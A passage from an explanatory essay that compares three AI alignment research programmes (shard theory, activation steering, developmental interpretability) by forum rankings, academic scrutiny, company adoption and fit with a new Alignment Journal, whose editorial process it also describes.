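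His claim to be first is fairly narrow. Under the GPT-2-XL post, he acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, but claimed that his team was the first to find such vectors without an optimization process. In their survey of earlier work, Turner and colleagues call the Plug-and-Play Language Model an early antecedent and put Inference-Time Intervention in the same category as their own method. A researcher who learned about steering from one of these could reasonably cite it instead of their work.

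Turner and colleagues also note that work on "representation engineering" followed theirs. That name is now in academic use, as in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. Turner deserves credit for seeing early how useful a simple subtraction could be. But the maze results were on the forum for seven months before the paper came out, so if citations are missing, some may be missing because the work was published there first. Shard theory faced the opposite complaint, that it had given new names to other people's ideas.

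Alignment researchers also survey their own field. Voters ranked one such survey, the 2023 "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety", 46th for its year, seven places above the developmental interpretability agenda. Such a survey can help newcomers and funders find a programme, but as its title suggests, it isn't meant to check anyone's results closely.

### Use by AI companies

Companies judge a method by whether it beats the ones they already have. Google DeepMind dropped its steering vector for Gemini 1.5 once prompting worked better, although Anthropic found a use for steering in its safety evaluations. A company's decision is good evidence of how useful a method is for a particular job, but that usefulness can change within one generation of models.

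This test is harder for developmental interpretability to pass, because patterning is expensive and a company could sensibly decline to use it even if the theory behind it were correct. Resolution's founders acknowledge that no small theory group has yet changed how companies train their best models.

Shard theory has no technique of its own that a company could adopt, and the success of the methods it helped inspire is little evidence that the theory is true.

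### The Alignment Journal

In 2026, the Alignment Journal began inviting researchers to submit selected papers for review, and it planned to accept submissions from anyone in October. In their plan for the journal, its founders call academic venues slow, opaque and short-sighted, and say that forums lack depth, filtering and a recognized form of certification. They want the journal to correct both sets of faults.

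Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage the journal, and a board of senior editors, eight at launch, decides what to publish. The board includes Murfet, Kosoy and professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London. The advisers include Irving and Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training language models on human feedback.

A senior editor usually recruits another editor to lead a paper's review. Papers under review appear on the journal's home page, where anyone with the right expertise can volunteer to review them. According to *An Alignment Journal*, the journal will pay reviewers and attribute their reviews. Reviewers will also write their own abstract for each paper, which should warn readers if the authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. The reviewers' abstract could give readers an expert's opinion in a few sentences, which neither a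 karma score nor an acceptance notice provides.

To be accepted by the journal, a paper has to be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time. Its main claim should still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Papers on singular learning theory fit these rules well. The GPT-2-XL paper would probably struggle, because the editors reject papers on training techniques that rest mainly on performance and are likely to be as strict about steering. They also reject without review interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, which could exclude the maze paper. An essay setting out an agenda needs a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and the main shard theory post might not qualify without a definition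 of a shard. But the editors welcome negative results, including attempts to formalize an idea that failed for a clear reason, so a failed attempt to define shards could still be published.

*An Alignment Journal* says the editors won't try to predict a paper's long-term effect on the world because doing so is neither feasible nor appropriate for an academic venue. A paper could therefore pass review without making AI safer.

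Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid in such a small field. Murfet is an editor, and Irving, an adviser, is his superior at Resolution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an early funder of Timaeus, also supports the journal. An adviser with no stake in the dispute can act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors. Murfet should also stay out of decisions about his colleagues' papers.

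### Comparing the three programmes

| Test | Shard theory | Activation steering | Developmental interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best place in LessWrong's review | 5th (2022) | 18th (2023) | 42nd (2023) |
| Academic scrutiny | Main claims are in forum posts with no agreed definition of a shard | An award at ACL, followed by papers on its unreliability | Proved theorems about Bayesian learning; the link to gradient descent is unproved |
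| Use by companies | No method of its own | Used to study models; prompting is usually better for control | No effect yet on how companies train their best models |
| Likely fit with the Alignment Journal | Poor without a formal definition | Poor for papers about performance, better for explanations of why steering fails | Good |

Shard theory did best with forum voters, although it has the least formal content of the three programmes. Developmental interpretability has the strongest mathematics but has had the least practical use. Activation steering did fairly well on most tests, partly because it is easy to try, which also made its failures easier to find.

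The tests aren't fully independent of each other either. Kosoy praised the developmental interpretability agenda in LessWrong's review and now helps decide what the Alignment Journal publishes. If the journal accepts papers from that programme, acceptance will be stronger evidence of their quality when the reviewers come from outside this community.
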